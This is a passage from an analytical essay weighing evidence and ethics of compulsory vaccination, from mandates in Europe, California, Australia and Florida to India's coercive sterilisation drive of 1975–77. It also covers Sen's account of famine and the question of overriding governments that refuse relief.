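Colgrove writes that "mandates work" and can raise uptake quickly. The evidence mostly supports him, but the gains vary, and it is hard to tell how much of them the mandates caused.

In Italy, measles vaccination at age two rose from about 87% in 2016, before a law made it compulsory, to 94.5% in 2019. This before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the law's effect from that of the 2017 outbreak, which would have frightened some parents into vaccinating anyway. Uptake of the pneumococcal vaccine, which the law did not make compulsory, also rose by a few points, so some of the improvement probably came from publicity, reminders or extra visits to clinics.

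The French law had its largest effect on the meningitis C vaccine, which parents had often skipped. About 76% of infants born in early 2018 had a first dose by seven months, compared with 39% of those born a year earlier. A jump that large in one year is unlikely to be a coincidence. But many parents of the older group may never have firmly refused the vaccine, since doctors had only recently begun recommending it at that age.

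California offers a better test because most other American states kept their laws unchanged. In a 2019 study in *PLOS Medicine*, Nyathi and colleagues combined data from other states into a "synthetic" California, weighted to resemble the real one before the law. MMR coverage among children starting school was about 3.3 percentage points higher in the real California than in the synthetic one. Non-medical exemptions fell by 2.4 points, but medical exemptions rose by 0.4, so about a sixth of the fall may have been parents switching to medical exemptions. Some doctors were granting doubtful medical exemptions, and legislators tightened those rules in 2019.

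The proportion of Australian five-year-olds who were up to date with their vaccinations rose from about 92% before "No Jab, No Pay" to about 95% by 2020. Coverage was already rising before the policy, and because the law changed nationwide at once, there is no good comparison group.

Gains of about three points can matter a great deal for a disease as infectious as measles, but they are no larger than the gain from paying Swedish adults to have a Covid vaccine. The comparison is rough, because a payment probably has more effect where fewer people are already vaccinated. Nobody seems to have tested whether paying Californian parents a similar amount would have worked as well as abolishing their exemptions, so premise 4 remains unproven even where a mandate succeeded.

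*The Ethics of Selective Mandatory Vaccination for COVID-19* describes mandates as generally targeting hesitant people, not staunch opponents. If so, mandates succeed largely with people who might also respond to payments and better service. Committed refusers may accept the penalty, homeschool their children or look for a cooperative doctor.

### Covid-19 certificates and Austria's mandate

During 2021 many European governments required people to show a certificate to enter restaurants, cinemas and other public places. At first a recent negative test was usually enough to get one. Odone and colleagues, in a commentary on Attwell and Hannah's work, called such rules a way to "nudge" people who want a social life. Attwell and Hannah reply that the word fits only where people can opt out, for example by taking a test. Some governments later dropped the testing option, so people who refused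 the vaccine could no longer go to these places.

Two teams estimated the effect of certificates by comparing uptake in countries that had them with models of what uptake would have been without them. Mills and Rüttenauer, in *The Lancet Public Health*, studied six countries and used 19 others for comparison. They found that vaccination rose from about 20 days before certificates took effect until about 40 days afterwards, mainly where uptake had been low. In France, they estimated about 56,000 additional doses per million people before the start date and 72,000 per million after it. They found no effect in Germany.

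Oliu-Barton and colleagues, in *Nature Communications*, estimated that certificates raised the vaccinated share of the population by the end of 2021 by 13 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany. They also estimated that certificates prevented about 4,000 deaths in France. The disagreement over Germany shows how much the estimates depend on the model. But both teams found a substantial effect in France, where people booked nearly a million appointments within a day of President Macron's announcement.

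These results don't show that certificates made restaurants much safer. Protection against infection faded within months, and the Omicron variant, which spread in late 2021, often infected vaccinated people. Attwell and Hannah cite a study of nine European countries whose governments moved towards strict mandates while overstating how well the policies would stop the disease from spreading. A government could still have defended certificates as a way to prevent severe illness and keep hospitals working, but that is a different argument from protecting other customers from infection.

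Austria had relied on persuasion for childhood vaccines, but it went further than any other European democracy in mandating Covid vaccination. In November 2021 its chancellor announced a mandate for the whole population. The law took effect for adults in February 2022, with fines of up to €3,600 and enforcement due to begin in mid-March. The government suspended it a week before enforcement was due, fined nobody, and repealed it that summer. The Omicron variant had made the vaccine less effective against infection, and the average case had become less severe. The health minister, Johannes Rauch, also said that the mandate had deeply divided Austrian society and was not getting people who had refused the vaccine to take it.

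Austria shows that officials do not always enforce a remedy once they have the legal power to do so. It is a less clear example of a government giving up compulsion while its remedy still worked well, because the vaccine still protected vaccinated people against severe disease but the argument that it protected others had weakened.

### Do mandates cause a backlash?

Compulsion can do more harm than good if it turns people against other vaccines. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm tested this in an experiment by asking participants in Germany to decide about two fictitious vaccinations. When the first was compulsory, people with negative attitudes to vaccination became angrier, and their uptake of the second, voluntary one was 39% lower than when both were voluntary. The effect may differ in size in real life, because refusing a fictitious vaccine is much less serious than leaving a real child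 unprotected. Still, the experiment suggests that a law covering only some vaccines could reduce uptake of the rest. That risk was one reason for France to require all of them.

Backlash against mandates has also been observed outside the laboratory, but its effects are harder to measure. Colgrove describes mass protests against Covid mandates in several countries and bills in American states to weaken much older school vaccine requirements. Attwell and Hannah report that California's childhood mandate hardened the views of both supporters and opponents. MacDonald and colleagues worry that anger over Covid rules could spread to routine childhood vaccines. Childhood vaccination coverage has fallen since the pandemic, but clinic closures, misinformation and declining trust in government may also have contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects from those of the backlash.

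### Is it right to compel vaccination?

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, argued in 2014 that nobody has a right to refuse vaccination if refusing puts others at risk. She compared refusal to firing a gun into the air in celebration. Most of the bullets hit nobody, but the state may still ban this because bystanders never agreed to the danger. Her argument applies Mill's harm principle, and it is strongest when an infection is common, dangerous and easy to pass on. A critic can reply that the gunman creates a risk by acting, whereas the refuser only declines to change her body, and that the risk she poses may be tiny where the disease is rare.

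Another libertarian, Jason Brennan, tried in 2018 to avoid having to show that any one refuser is dangerous. He argued that people must not take part in a collectively harmful activity, even if their own contribution makes almost no difference. One unvaccinated person may infect nobody, but many together can sustain an epidemic. The argument helps explain why a state might regulate all refusers alike, but it leaves open how many refusals a community can tolerate before they become a collective harm.

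In a 2020 article, Alberto Giubilini, an ethicist at Oxford, appealed to fairness and compared compulsory vaccination to taxation. He argued that because herd immunity benefits everyone, everyone who safely can should help to provide it, even if enough other people already do. On this view, a free-rider acts unfairly even without harming anyone. The argument does not depend on premise 3, because it allows the state to demand a contribution it does not need. But a vaccine, unlike a tax, enters the body. If fairness is the only concern, a refuser could perhaps compensate by paying a fee towards the health service.

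None of these arguments explains why mandates include tetanus, which people catch from contaminated wounds and not from each other. All four laws that Attwell and Hannah studied cover it. The best justification is the child's interest. Mill's objection to paternalism does not apply, because a parent who refuses tetanus vaccine is deciding for someone else. States already overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion for a dying child. Skipping one vaccine usually carries a much smaller risk, so the case for overruling parents is weaker, especially if the penalty is exclusion from nursery, which falls partly on the child.

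The European Court of Human Rights considered these questions in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Pavel Vavřička had refused to vaccinate his two children and was fined about €110. Other parents complained that nurseries had turned their children away. By 16 votes to one, the judges held that the Czech law interfered with private life but did not violate the European Convention on Human Rights. They gave weight to children's interests and to solidarity with people who cannot be vaccinated.

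Gibelli and colleagues draw several conditions for mandates from the ruling. A mandate must protect public health and answer a "pressing social need", such as low voluntary uptake. The vaccines must be safe, and the law must exempt people for whom they are medically unsuitable. The state may impose penalties that people can appeal, but it may not vaccinate anyone by force. The judges allowed mandates but did not require them, so the ruling supports only the claim that this kind of coercion is permissible.

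Forced vaccination is worse than a fine because it violates bodily integrity, a person's control over what others do to her body. A fine leaves her that control, but the pressure to avoid it still affects her consent. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* points out that a parent who vaccinates to avoid exclusion from school is not giving the free consent that doctors normally seek. It accepts that such pressure can be justified, but only if it is proportionate and necessary.

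A mandate is necessary only if no less restrictive policy would be enough. According to Colgrove, many supporters of compulsory vaccination agree that governments should use mandates only when there is evidence that voluntary means would not be enough. By that standard, Italy had a stronger case in 2017 than Australia or California did in 2015, because its coverage was much lower and years of effort had not raised it enough. Giubilini's fairness argument would permit compulsion in all three, so whether a mandate is justified depends heavily on whether its aim is to stop a disease or to share a burden.

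In *Public Health as If People Mattered* (2025), Michael Cannon of the libertarian Cato Institute argues for a different limit. He considers public health measures legitimate only as far as they minimise total violence in society. He defines violence as touching or confining people without their consent, which includes both infecting someone who has not accepted the risk and holding someone down to vaccinate them. If, for simplicity, each unwanted injection and each unwanted infection counts equally, forcing ten people to accept a vaccine is justified only if it prevents more than ten unwanted infections. Mandating a vaccine that protects the recipient but barely reduces transmission would fail this test, even if it saved many lives.

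Cannon does not count conditions on benefits as physical coercion, so Australia's "No Jab, No Pay" would largely fall outside his limit. He compares such conditions to either party refusing a transaction. He admits that this is open to challenge, since withholding life-saving care feels coercive, but thinks a broader definition would have to count every price rise as coercion. Nozick's baseline would avoid this problem. Withdrawing a childcare subsidy that a parent has received for years works as a threat, as withdrawing routine foreign aid does, but an ordinary price rise does not, because customers expect prices to change.

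### Florida and the loosening of American mandates

American vaccine law became stricter for several years after 2015, as New York and Maine followed California in ending non-medical exemptions. More recently, the trend has reversed. A federal judge ordered Mississippi to accept religious exemptions in 2023, and West Virginia's governor tried to introduce them by executive order in 2025. KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* cites an Associated Press count of at least 350 anti-vaccine bills in state legislatures in 2025, many of them about school requirements. Many such bills fail, and every state still has school requirements, which 81% of parents in a national poll supported.

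Florida has tried to go furthest in withdrawing mandates. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that the state would work to end every vaccine mandate, and said that each one "drips with disdain and slavery". When CNN asked whether officials had estimated how many more people would fall ill, he answered "Absolutely not" and said the issue was one of right and wrong, as WLRN's *Florida's plan to end vaccine mandates hits a road bump* (2026) reports. He has since argued that parents who make their own choices create a stronger public health system, according to CBS News' *Family physicians ask administrative court to halt Florida's plan*.

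His plan has met resistance from within his own party. No legislator filed a bill in 2026 to repeal all the mandates. Florida's Senate passed a narrower bill that would have let parents refuse vaccines on grounds of conscience, as England did in 1898, and not only for religious or medical reasons. But in April the Republican speaker of the House, Daniel Perez, refused to take it up. He was concerned about children attending school without vaccines "that have been working for decades", as WUSF's *After House again shelves Medical Freedom bill, supporters vow to continue fight* (2026) reports.

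Florida's health department can act alone on four vaccines because its own rules, not a statute, require them. They protect against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. The department is still trying to remove those requirements but has dropped a plan to widen exemptions for the other vaccines, according to CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions*. In October family doctors challenged the repeal, arguing that the department had missed legal deadlines and exceeded its authority. The timetable now depends on the outcome of that challenge (Pedersen (2026), *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*). A hearing is due to start on 14 December 2026, and the judge has refused to limit the number of people challenging the repeal (Sexton (2026), *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine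 rule challenge grows by two*).

These disputes coincide with the worst American measles outbreaks in more than three decades. The country had 2,289 cases in 2025, according to *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026), and 5,412 in 2026 by 12 November. At least ten people died of measles in 2026, up from three in 2025 (HealthDay, *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says*, 2026). On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on the same day (The Rio Times, *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status*, 2026), and Canada had lost its status a year earlier (PAHO, 2025).

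This resurgence happened even though every state had a mandate. Florida's proposals did not cause it, since the state still requires the measles vaccine. MMR coverage among American kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, and outbreaks took hold in communities where it was much lower. With 5,412 cases in a population of about 340 million, the average resident had roughly a one in 63,000 chance of a confirmed infection. The risk was far higher in a town with an outbreak and many unvaccinated children. Flanigan's comparison with gunfire is therefore much more persuasive in some places than in others, but a state-wide mandate applies equally in all of them.

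### What withdrawal does to the claim of inevitability

England stopped requiring smallpox vaccination while it had a good and improving vaccine and many parents were still refusing it. This shows that a government with an effective remedy does not have to keep forcing it on people. But England fined parents for decades before it stopped, so its example does not refute the claim that such a government will use force at some point.

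Britain's present policy is a better test of that broader claim. The country has an excellent measles vaccine, coverage below 95% and recurring outbreaks, yet its government has chosen not to pass a mandate, though it could. A defender of the argument can reply that Britain has not yet exhausted milder means, such as payments or more convenient clinics, but neither had Australia or California when they turned to coercion. Failed persuasion therefore does not explain which governments compel vaccination.

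Withdrawal can be reversed. Italian officials expected for years that vaccination would become formally voluntary, but the government restored compulsion in 2017. In Florida, Ladapo has continued trying to remove mandates while measles has spread across the country, so governments do not always relax mandates when a disease seems remote and tighten them when it returns. He has the vaccines and the legal power to keep requiring four of them, but he rejects compulsion on principle.

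## Sterilisation in India, 1975–1977: coercion justified by the fear of hunger

Between April 1976 and March 1977, government doctors in India sterilised about 8.1 million people, three times as many as in the year before. The drive took place during the Emergency, the 21 months from June 1975 in which the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties. Officials justified coercion by arguing that too many births would leave the country unable to feed itself. The usual argument for compulsory vaccination, that people who refuse it can infect others, did not apply to men who refused a vasectomy.

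### Why officials thought sterilisation would prevent hunger

The reasoning went back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. In the mid-1960s the monsoon failed in successive years and India needed foreign grain. The United States supplied it but tied the shipments to Indian commitments on population control (Sreenivas, 2021, *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*). Sushila Nayar, the health minister, found it "very humiliating" to ask for aid and said that Indians had a duty to have fewer children. In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s.

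Many officials who accepted the forecast did not trust the poor to keep using condoms or pills. R. A. Gopalaswami, independent India's first census commissioner, thought such methods suited people "who can be largely left to themselves", but recommended surgical sterilisation for the mass of the population.

The government first tried the intrauterine device (IUD), which works for years after a doctor inserts it. Staff inserted about 800,000 in 1965–66, often hastily and without aftercare. Women suffered pain and bleeding, and from 1967 they refused the device in large numbers. Officials blamed rumour and ignorance. They then found sterilisation more attractive because it needed a person's agreement only once and they could measure success by counting operations.

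Foreign donors shared the fear and helped to pay for the programme. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, had supported Indian family planning since the 1950s. The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* reports that the foundation's help came with conditions, including a national population control programme. The US government's aid agency became the largest foreign donor in 1966. Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, compared population pressure to the threat of nuclear war in a 1969 speech reported by Dawn. However, he wanted governments to offer family planning and let people decide whether to use it. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that the Bank gave India $66 million for its sterilisation programmes between 1972 and 1980.

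But foreign money never exceeded 10% of India's health budget, and Gopalaswami had called for a national population policy in 1951, well before most of that money arrived. Donors made the policy better funded and more respectable, but the Indian state had the power over people who refused, as it did in the smallpox campaign.

### From emergency powers to police round-ups

The Emergency removed most of the ways people could resist. The government censored newspapers from 26 June 1975 and detained nearly 35,000 people without trial, according to India's Press Information Bureau. It also suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a detention. Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, held no government office but took charge of the sterilisation drive and toured the country pressing local officials for results.

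In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a National Population Policy. Two years earlier he had told a United Nations conference that development was the best contraceptive, but the new policy held that India could not wait for development. It tied 8% of central aid to the states to their family planning results. It ruled out nationwide compulsory sterilisation "at least for the time being". *India's Population Policy* (Gulhati, 1977), a World Bank staff paper, points out that it did so only because India lacked the medical and administrative means. This is unusually direct support for the prediction that capacity leads to coercion, since the government said it held back because it did not yet have enough capacity.

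The policy let states pass their own compulsory sterilisation laws. Maharashtra's legislature passed such a bill in August 1976, but the president never approved it. Officials sterilised millions of people without any law requiring the operation.

They relied on targets. The central government set a number for each state, and the states divided it among districts, clinics and individual employees. The following figures come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), which draws on the Shah Commission, the official inquiry into the Emergency:

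| State or territory | Sterilisations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

Madhya Pradesh performed nearly nine times as many operations as in the previous year, while Kerala missed its target. Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest in the north. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) cites an earlier study which found that distance from Delhi could account for two-thirds of the variation between states.

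Government employees felt the pressure first. In Uttar Pradesh the state withheld the June 1976 wages of more than 24,000 health workers who had missed their sterilisation quotas. Bihar's most senior civil servant ordered formal reprimands for health staff who missed their targets, the loss of pay rises for those below 75% of target, and dismissal for those below 50%. Employees could avoid punishment by having the operation themselves or by producing certificates showing that they had "motivated" others to have it.

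Employees passed the threat on to people who depended on them. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo, whom Sreenivas quotes, wrote that the pressure "accumulated downwards" until it reached people with nothing to offer but their bodies. One Delhi schoolteacher announced that pupils would fail their exams unless their parents handed over sterilisation certificates. Housing officials demanded certificates before allotting plots to families whose homes the government had demolished. In some places people needed a certificate for subsidised food, irrigation water or treatment at a public clinic. Middlemen began to trade in certificates, so someone with money could buy proof that a poorer person had had the operation.

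Where this was not enough, officials used the police, as in the night raid on Uttawar, where men had to choose between sterilisation and weapons charges. Singh and Vincent cite evidence that police elsewhere used weapons and tear gas. Villagers warned each other when a sterilisation team was coming, and many hid.

### How payments gave way to threats

India had paid people to be sterilised long before the Emergency. Madras, later renamed Tamil Nadu, offered 30 rupees. In July 1971, a mass camp in Ernakulam, Kerala, attracted more than 63,000 men with gifts and a payment that Gulhati puts at 114 rupees. Most men at such camps were labourers who earned less than 100 rupees a month.

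On Nozick's account this was an offer, because a labourer who stayed away was no poorer than before, but it was still troubling. Attendance rose when crops failed, and the historian Gyan Prakash told California Healthline that the payments were coercive because the choice was "between going hungry and, and not going hungry", which is Feinberg's test for a coercive offer. Paying a hungry man to have a vasectomy is also much more serious than paying him to have his child vaccinated, since surgeons at the time treated vasectomy as permanent and he might later want another child.

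In 1976 the payments rose to between 70 and 150 rupees, and people with two children or fewer received the most. But the drive no longer depended on the payments. Sur summarises a survey of sterilised people in four northern and central states. About 72% said they had gone because of government officials, 19% said they had gone on their own initiative, and the rest had followed friends or relatives. Nobody mentioned money as a reason. Some may have been embarrassed to admit it, but the answers fit the rest of the evidence about that year.

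A nurse expects to receive the wages she has earned, and a family with a ration card expects to use it. Withholding either from people who refuse sterilisation leaves them worse off than before, so it is a threat by both Nozick's ordinary baseline and his moral one. Officials could still call both the old payment for sterilisation and the new condition "incentives", because each made sterilisation more attractive than refusal.

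Gulhati explains that this kind of threat was easy to make because the Indian government had so much to withhold. It was an employer, lender and landlord almost everywhere, and it issued licences and ration cards. He adds that the distinction between "civilized pressure" and coercion made little practical difference when citizens could seldom challenge officials in court. Most of the power the drive required came from services the state already provided, including the cheap food that was supposed to protect people from hunger.

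### Deaths, the 1977 election and lasting distrust

The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation during the Emergency, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs; Sur gives 1,778. This is about one death for every 6,000 operations over the two years. The true number was probably higher, because the count depends on complaints and clinics provided little or no aftercare. There were also 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. In Uttar Pradesh, surgeons operated on 11,434 people with fewer than two children and on 69 people over 55. Sterilising these last two groups did little to serve the targets' purpose of slowing population growth, because the first had contributed little to that growth and the second were unlikely to have many more children.

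In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March. Her Congress party lost power nationally for the first time since independence, and she lost her own seat. Malkin's *The Issue that Inflamed India*, a report for *Time*, named sterilisation as the issue that had cost her the election. The regional pattern supports this. Congress won no seats in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar but did much better in the south, where the drive had been milder. However, voters had other grievances, including slum clearances and the arrest of opposition leaders, whose severity also varied by region. Congress returned to power in 1980, which makes it hard to read the 1977 result as a lasting verdict on population control.

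The new government rejected compulsion within weeks. Sterilisations fell from more than eight million to fewer than one million in 1977–78, so voluntary demand, or at least willingness to deal with the government's doctors, had collapsed.

The economist Sur found that people in states with more excess sterilisations in 1976–77 were less likely to use public clinics four decades later, even though private practitioners charge fees and often have no medical qualifications. An average level of exposure reduced use by an estimated 18.6 percentage points. To test whether the sterilisations caused this, he used each state capital's distance from Delhi to represent pressure from Sanjay Gandhi. The method works only if distance from Delhi affects clinic use in no other way. He checked that distance did not predict population growth, income or earlier sterilisation rates, but northern and southern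 India differ in many other ways, so the estimate may still be too large.

Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, report that child vaccination rates were lower where officials had carried out excessive numbers of sterilisations, probably because parents had lost trust. Fear of sterilisation later hampered the polio campaign too. Singh and Vincent also found that murders rose by about 17% in the districts with the most coercion, relative to other districts. Their explanation, that humiliation and trauma made men more violent, is plausible but harder to test than the increase.

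### Did India need the operations to feed itself?

Indian farmers were already growing much more food when the drive began. New varieties of wheat reached India in 1963, and the government imported large quantities of seed during the food crisis of 1965–67. Within five years, in what became known as the Green Revolution, the wheat harvest had grown by 150% and the rice harvest by more than 30%, according to Sreenivas. McNamara visited India in November 1976, two months after sterilisations peaked at 1.7 million a month. His prepared arrival statement, included in the World Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976), described the grain situation as "very heartening". The same briefs contain his schedule, which included a meeting with Karan Singh.

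The wheat figure overstates how secure India's food supply was, because farmers also grew rice, millet and pulses, whose harvests rose more slowly or hardly at all. According to official statistics, total grain output rose by 35%, from about 89 million tonnes in 1964–65, the last good year before the droughts, to 121 million in 1975–76. The population grew by about a quarter over the same period, so grain per person rose by roughly 8%. Part of even this gain was due to the weather, which, according to an EBSCO reference article, was unusually good during the Emergency. In 1976–77 output fell to about 111 million tonnes.

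These numbers refute the forecast that population was about to outrun food. They do not show that rapid population growth was harmless. Gulhati, who opposed the coercion, still assumed that India needed a lower birth rate. More grain did not end hunger, because many people had no land to grow it on and too little money to buy it.

Even if the forecast had been right, sterilisation would have been a poor way to prevent a famine, because it does nothing to feed people who are already alive. Doctors sterilised about 5.5 million more people in 1976–77 than in the year before. If each extra operation had prevented one birth, the population of about 620 million would eventually have been less than 1% smaller. Many operations probably prevented no births. In seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62% of men who had vasectomies had wives aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. A worker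 with a quota has good reason to look for such men, because they are the easiest to persuade and count as much towards it as anyone else.

Singh and Vincent found no evidence that the drive reduced fertility. They compared districts with more and less coercion, so they could have missed a small effect across the whole country. But if the drive had produced the large and rapid fall in births that the policy needed, fertility should have fallen at least somewhat more in the districts with the most coercion.

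Premise 3, that the solution fails unless the refusers take part, is also weaker here than in vaccination, because birth rates have no equivalent of the herd immunity threshold. Each couple who want fewer children and obtain contraception lower the birth rate, whatever their neighbours do.

In a 1971–72 survey of 120 villages in Uttar Pradesh, nearly half of the wives wanted no more children, but only 14% were using contraception. Villagers reported little contact with family planning workers, which the researchers attributed partly to absent and poorly trained staff. Maharashtra's health minister said of compulsory sterilisation, "We have tried every trick in the book". Yet family planning had never received even 2% of government development spending. *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, a critique published at the time, objected that some regions facing forced sterilisation had no voluntary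 services.

The programme had also ignored what women asked for. Sreenivas quotes reports from around 1960 in which village women wanted treatment for infertility, help for the children they already had and a school for their daughters. But in 1966 the government relieved its family planning department of responsibility for the health of mothers and children, so that staff could concentrate on birth control.

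### Kerala, Tamil Nadu and China

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1990s that schools and health care for women reduce births at least as fast as compulsion does. He compared two Indian states with China, which introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and enforced it with fines, job losses and sometimes forced abortion. His measure was the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates:

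| Place | 1979 | 1991 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 37% |

Kerala's fertility began above China's and ended below it, without a one-child rule. Wealth does not explain this. The indices in Gulhati put Kerala's income per person in the early 1970s at about four-fifths of the Indian average, its female literacy at 2.8 times the average, and its rural infant mortality at half the average. Parents who expect their children to survive have less reason to have extra ones, and educated women tend to marry later and have more say in how many children they have.

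One reply is that Sen's starting date favours his case. China's fertility had already fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1979, faster than it later fell in either Indian state, under an earlier campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. That campaign relied partly on persuasion and better access to contraception, but the sociologist Martin Whyte and his colleagues have argued that it was also highly coercive. If they are right, China's experience as a whole is some evidence that pressure can bring births down quickly, even though fertility fell by little more under the one-child policy than it did in Kerala without one.

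Another reply is that Kerala is exceptional because it had a long tradition of educating girls, which a government could not have reproduced in Uttar Pradesh within a few years. This is a fair point about speed, but force did not quickly produce low fertility there either. Uttar Pradesh experienced far more force than Kerala in 1976, yet in 1991 its women still had about five children each, nearly three times as many as women in Kerala.

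The third difficulty is that neither state relied on schools and clinics alone. Kerala held the huge vasectomy camps of 1970 and 1971, and Tamil Nadu had paid for sterilisations since the 1950s and exceeded its target during the Emergency. Family planning workers in both states still had targets in the 1980s. Sen's figures are therefore good evidence that a poor society can reduce births rapidly without legal compulsion, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any pressure. They also cover only three cases. Nobody can observe what China's birth rate would have been without the one-child policy, though the comparison makes it hard to claim that the policy was necessary.

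### Who could correct the forecast?

A forecast of famine is easier to abuse than a claim about a vaccine. Doctors can test whether a vaccine works before a government makes it compulsory, but a prediction about food in ten or twenty years may not be proved wrong until long after people have been sterilised. Those who would be harmed by a mistake therefore need a way to challenge the prediction in time to stop the operations.

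In 1976, Indian newspapers could not report freely on the sterilisation camps, and many opposition politicians were in prison. Even within the programme, Gulhati writes, orders went down from the capital but little information came back. The population policy claimed, without citing evidence, that the public was ready for much stricter measures. Sen similarly argued that governments that face elections and a free press have stronger reasons to prevent famine.

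The better harvests were well known, and the World Bank's president had come prepared to celebrate them. But the people who knew about them were not themselves at risk of sterilisation, and they had built careers, budgets and quotas around the danger of overpopulation. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (Williams, 2014) describes family planning under the Emergency as a technocratic fix for poverty. This helps explain why a good harvest changed so little, since the government could always point to the poor to justify more operations.

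Voters stopped the forced vasectomies at the first opportunity, but the belief behind them persisted. The new government kept the goal of lower fertility, and surgeons increasingly sterilised women, whom the inquiry into the Emergency had largely overlooked. Gandhi received the United Nations Population Award in 1983, and India kept its national sterilisation targets until 1996.

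## Famine relief when those in control refuse it

By the mid-1970s India harvested more grain per person and still had hungry people, and the same is now true of the world. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* put the world's food supply in 2023 at 3,016 kilocalories per person per day, the first time it had passed 3,000. An average person needs roughly 2,350, and even Africa's average supply, 2,556, was above that. These figures include food that households waste but leave out the 35% of the world's cereals that farmers feed to animals. Yet about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026) reports that this was 61 million more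 than in 2019.

If each of these people lacks 300 kilocalories a day, making up the shortfall would take less than 1% of the food the world already has. So the capacity to end hunger exists, at least in food production.

Most hungry people are too poor to buy enough food. They have not refused aid, and no army is keeping them from a market. Ending their hunger by compulsion would mean compelling taxpayers in rich countries, to whom Singer's duty to aid also applies. Using force against those who control a territory becomes an issue when they keep food out or turn relief away.

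### Sen on why people starve

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, distinguished between people not having enough to eat and there not being enough to eat. Everyone owns something, even if it is only the ability to work, and can trade it or use it to produce goods. Sen called the set of all combinations of goods a person can obtain this way their exchange entitlement. State benefits add to this set. A person is exposed to starvation when none of the combinations includes enough food, unless charity makes up the difference.

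A person can therefore starve without any fall in the food supply if wages fall, jobs disappear or other people grow richer and bid up prices. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) cites a report that maize prices in Malawi rose by 340% almost overnight. A labourer's daily wage, which had bought four kilograms, then bought only 0.9. Sen also compared a hired farm worker with a sharecropper, who keeps part of the harvest. If a cyclone destroys some of the crop, the farmer may dismiss the worker, who then has no income, while the sharecropper still has a smaller share to eat.

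Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. He argued that Bengal had enough food for everyone that year, though some historians think the shortage was worse than he allowed. Even if they are right, his general point still implies that relief can consist of wages from public works as well as grain, and that a government that wants to prevent a famine usually can.

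In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) claimed that "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country" with a relatively free press. In such countries, newspapers report hunger early, and ministers who ignore it expect to lose the next election. India had famines until shortly before independence but none, he said, once it had competing parties and a free press. Nearly 30 million people died in China between 1958 and 1961 while the government kept disastrous policies in place for three years, because no opposition or newspaper could attack them.

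Critics have offered several counterexamples to Sen's claim about democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, points to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. Rubin, in *The Niger Famine*, classes the 2005 crisis in Niger as a famine and attributes it to unfavourable terms of trade, meaning that what people sold bought too little food. This explanation supports Sen's account of starvation, but the famine counts against his claim about democracy because Niger had an elected government.

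Malawi is the best documented case. It had held elections that observers judged substantially free and fair, and its private newspapers were fairly outspoken, although the government controlled the main radio stations. Rubin reports one estimate of 300 to 500 deaths and another of 1,000 to 3,000, while surveys scaled up to the whole country gave 46,000 to 85,000 hunger-related deaths, not all necessarily due to the famine. Rubin blames a weak government that depended on foreign donors just as its relations with them were deteriorating.

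These cases refute the claim that democracies never have famines. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that democracies avoid famines on the scale of Bengal or China, since even the highest figure for Malawi is a small fraction of either. Sen's version is harder to refute, perhaps too hard, because it covers only "substantial" famines and because "democratic" is a flexible term. *Sen on famines and democracy*, a 2005 blog post, counts Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as a democracy for the purposes of the theory, because voters could in principle remove him and newspapers would have reported a famine.

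### When overriding a government reduces coercion

Soldiers who turn back a grain convoy leave the villagers it was meant for worse off than if nobody had interfered, often to make them surrender or leave. If a foreign force pushes past those soldiers and unloads the grain, it overrides whoever gave the order, but the villagers face less coercion than before and are still free to refuse the food.

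The situation changes if the government represents the villagers. They may have debated the food, decided that it threatens their crops or their health, and elected people who promised to keep it out. An outsider who delivers it anyway overrides a decision that is theirs to make. The harm principle might still justify this if the refusal endangered someone else, but the outsider could not claim to be freeing anyone.

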